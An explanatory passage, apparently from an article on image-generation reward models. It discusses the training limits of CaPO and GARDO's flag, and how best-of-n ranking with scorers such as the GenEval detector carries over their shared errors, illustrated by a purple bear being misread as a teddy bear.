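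Lee, Li and colleagues note that training on images made in advance, as CaPO does, often converges slowly, and that the original model's abilities limit some improvements, such as text rendering. They chose the final checkpoint by its win rate on validation prompts, as scored by the reward models. This automates early stopping but can't detect damage that those models miss.

### When a scorer only ranks images

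These limits on training don't repair the scorer. A KL penalty applies only when an image model is trained on the score, so it can't stop a leaderboard from overrating polished images or a data filter from discarding unusual paintings. Dropping the division or converting one scorer's outputs into win rates leaves the order of the images unchanged, so best-of-n sampling would return the same image. A separate pairwise judge could choose a different image, but it would replace the scorer.

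GARDO's flag could still help people decide which images to check, because computing it requires only the three scores. Automatically rejecting flagged images would be another ensemble rule, and like the others it would miss errors that the scorers share.

Ranking images by score can achieve much of what training does, so these errors matter even to developers who never train on a score. Zhang and Liu found that using the GenEval detector to choose the best of eight images from the original model recovered 90% of the training gain on five of the benchmark's six skills, and 41% on the sixth, the relative position of objects. For the prompt "a purple bear", the detector wrongly rejected every image because the original model always drew a toy, which the detector classed as a teddy bear. Generating more images didn't help, but every image passed when the researchers had the detector look for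 a teddy bear instead.
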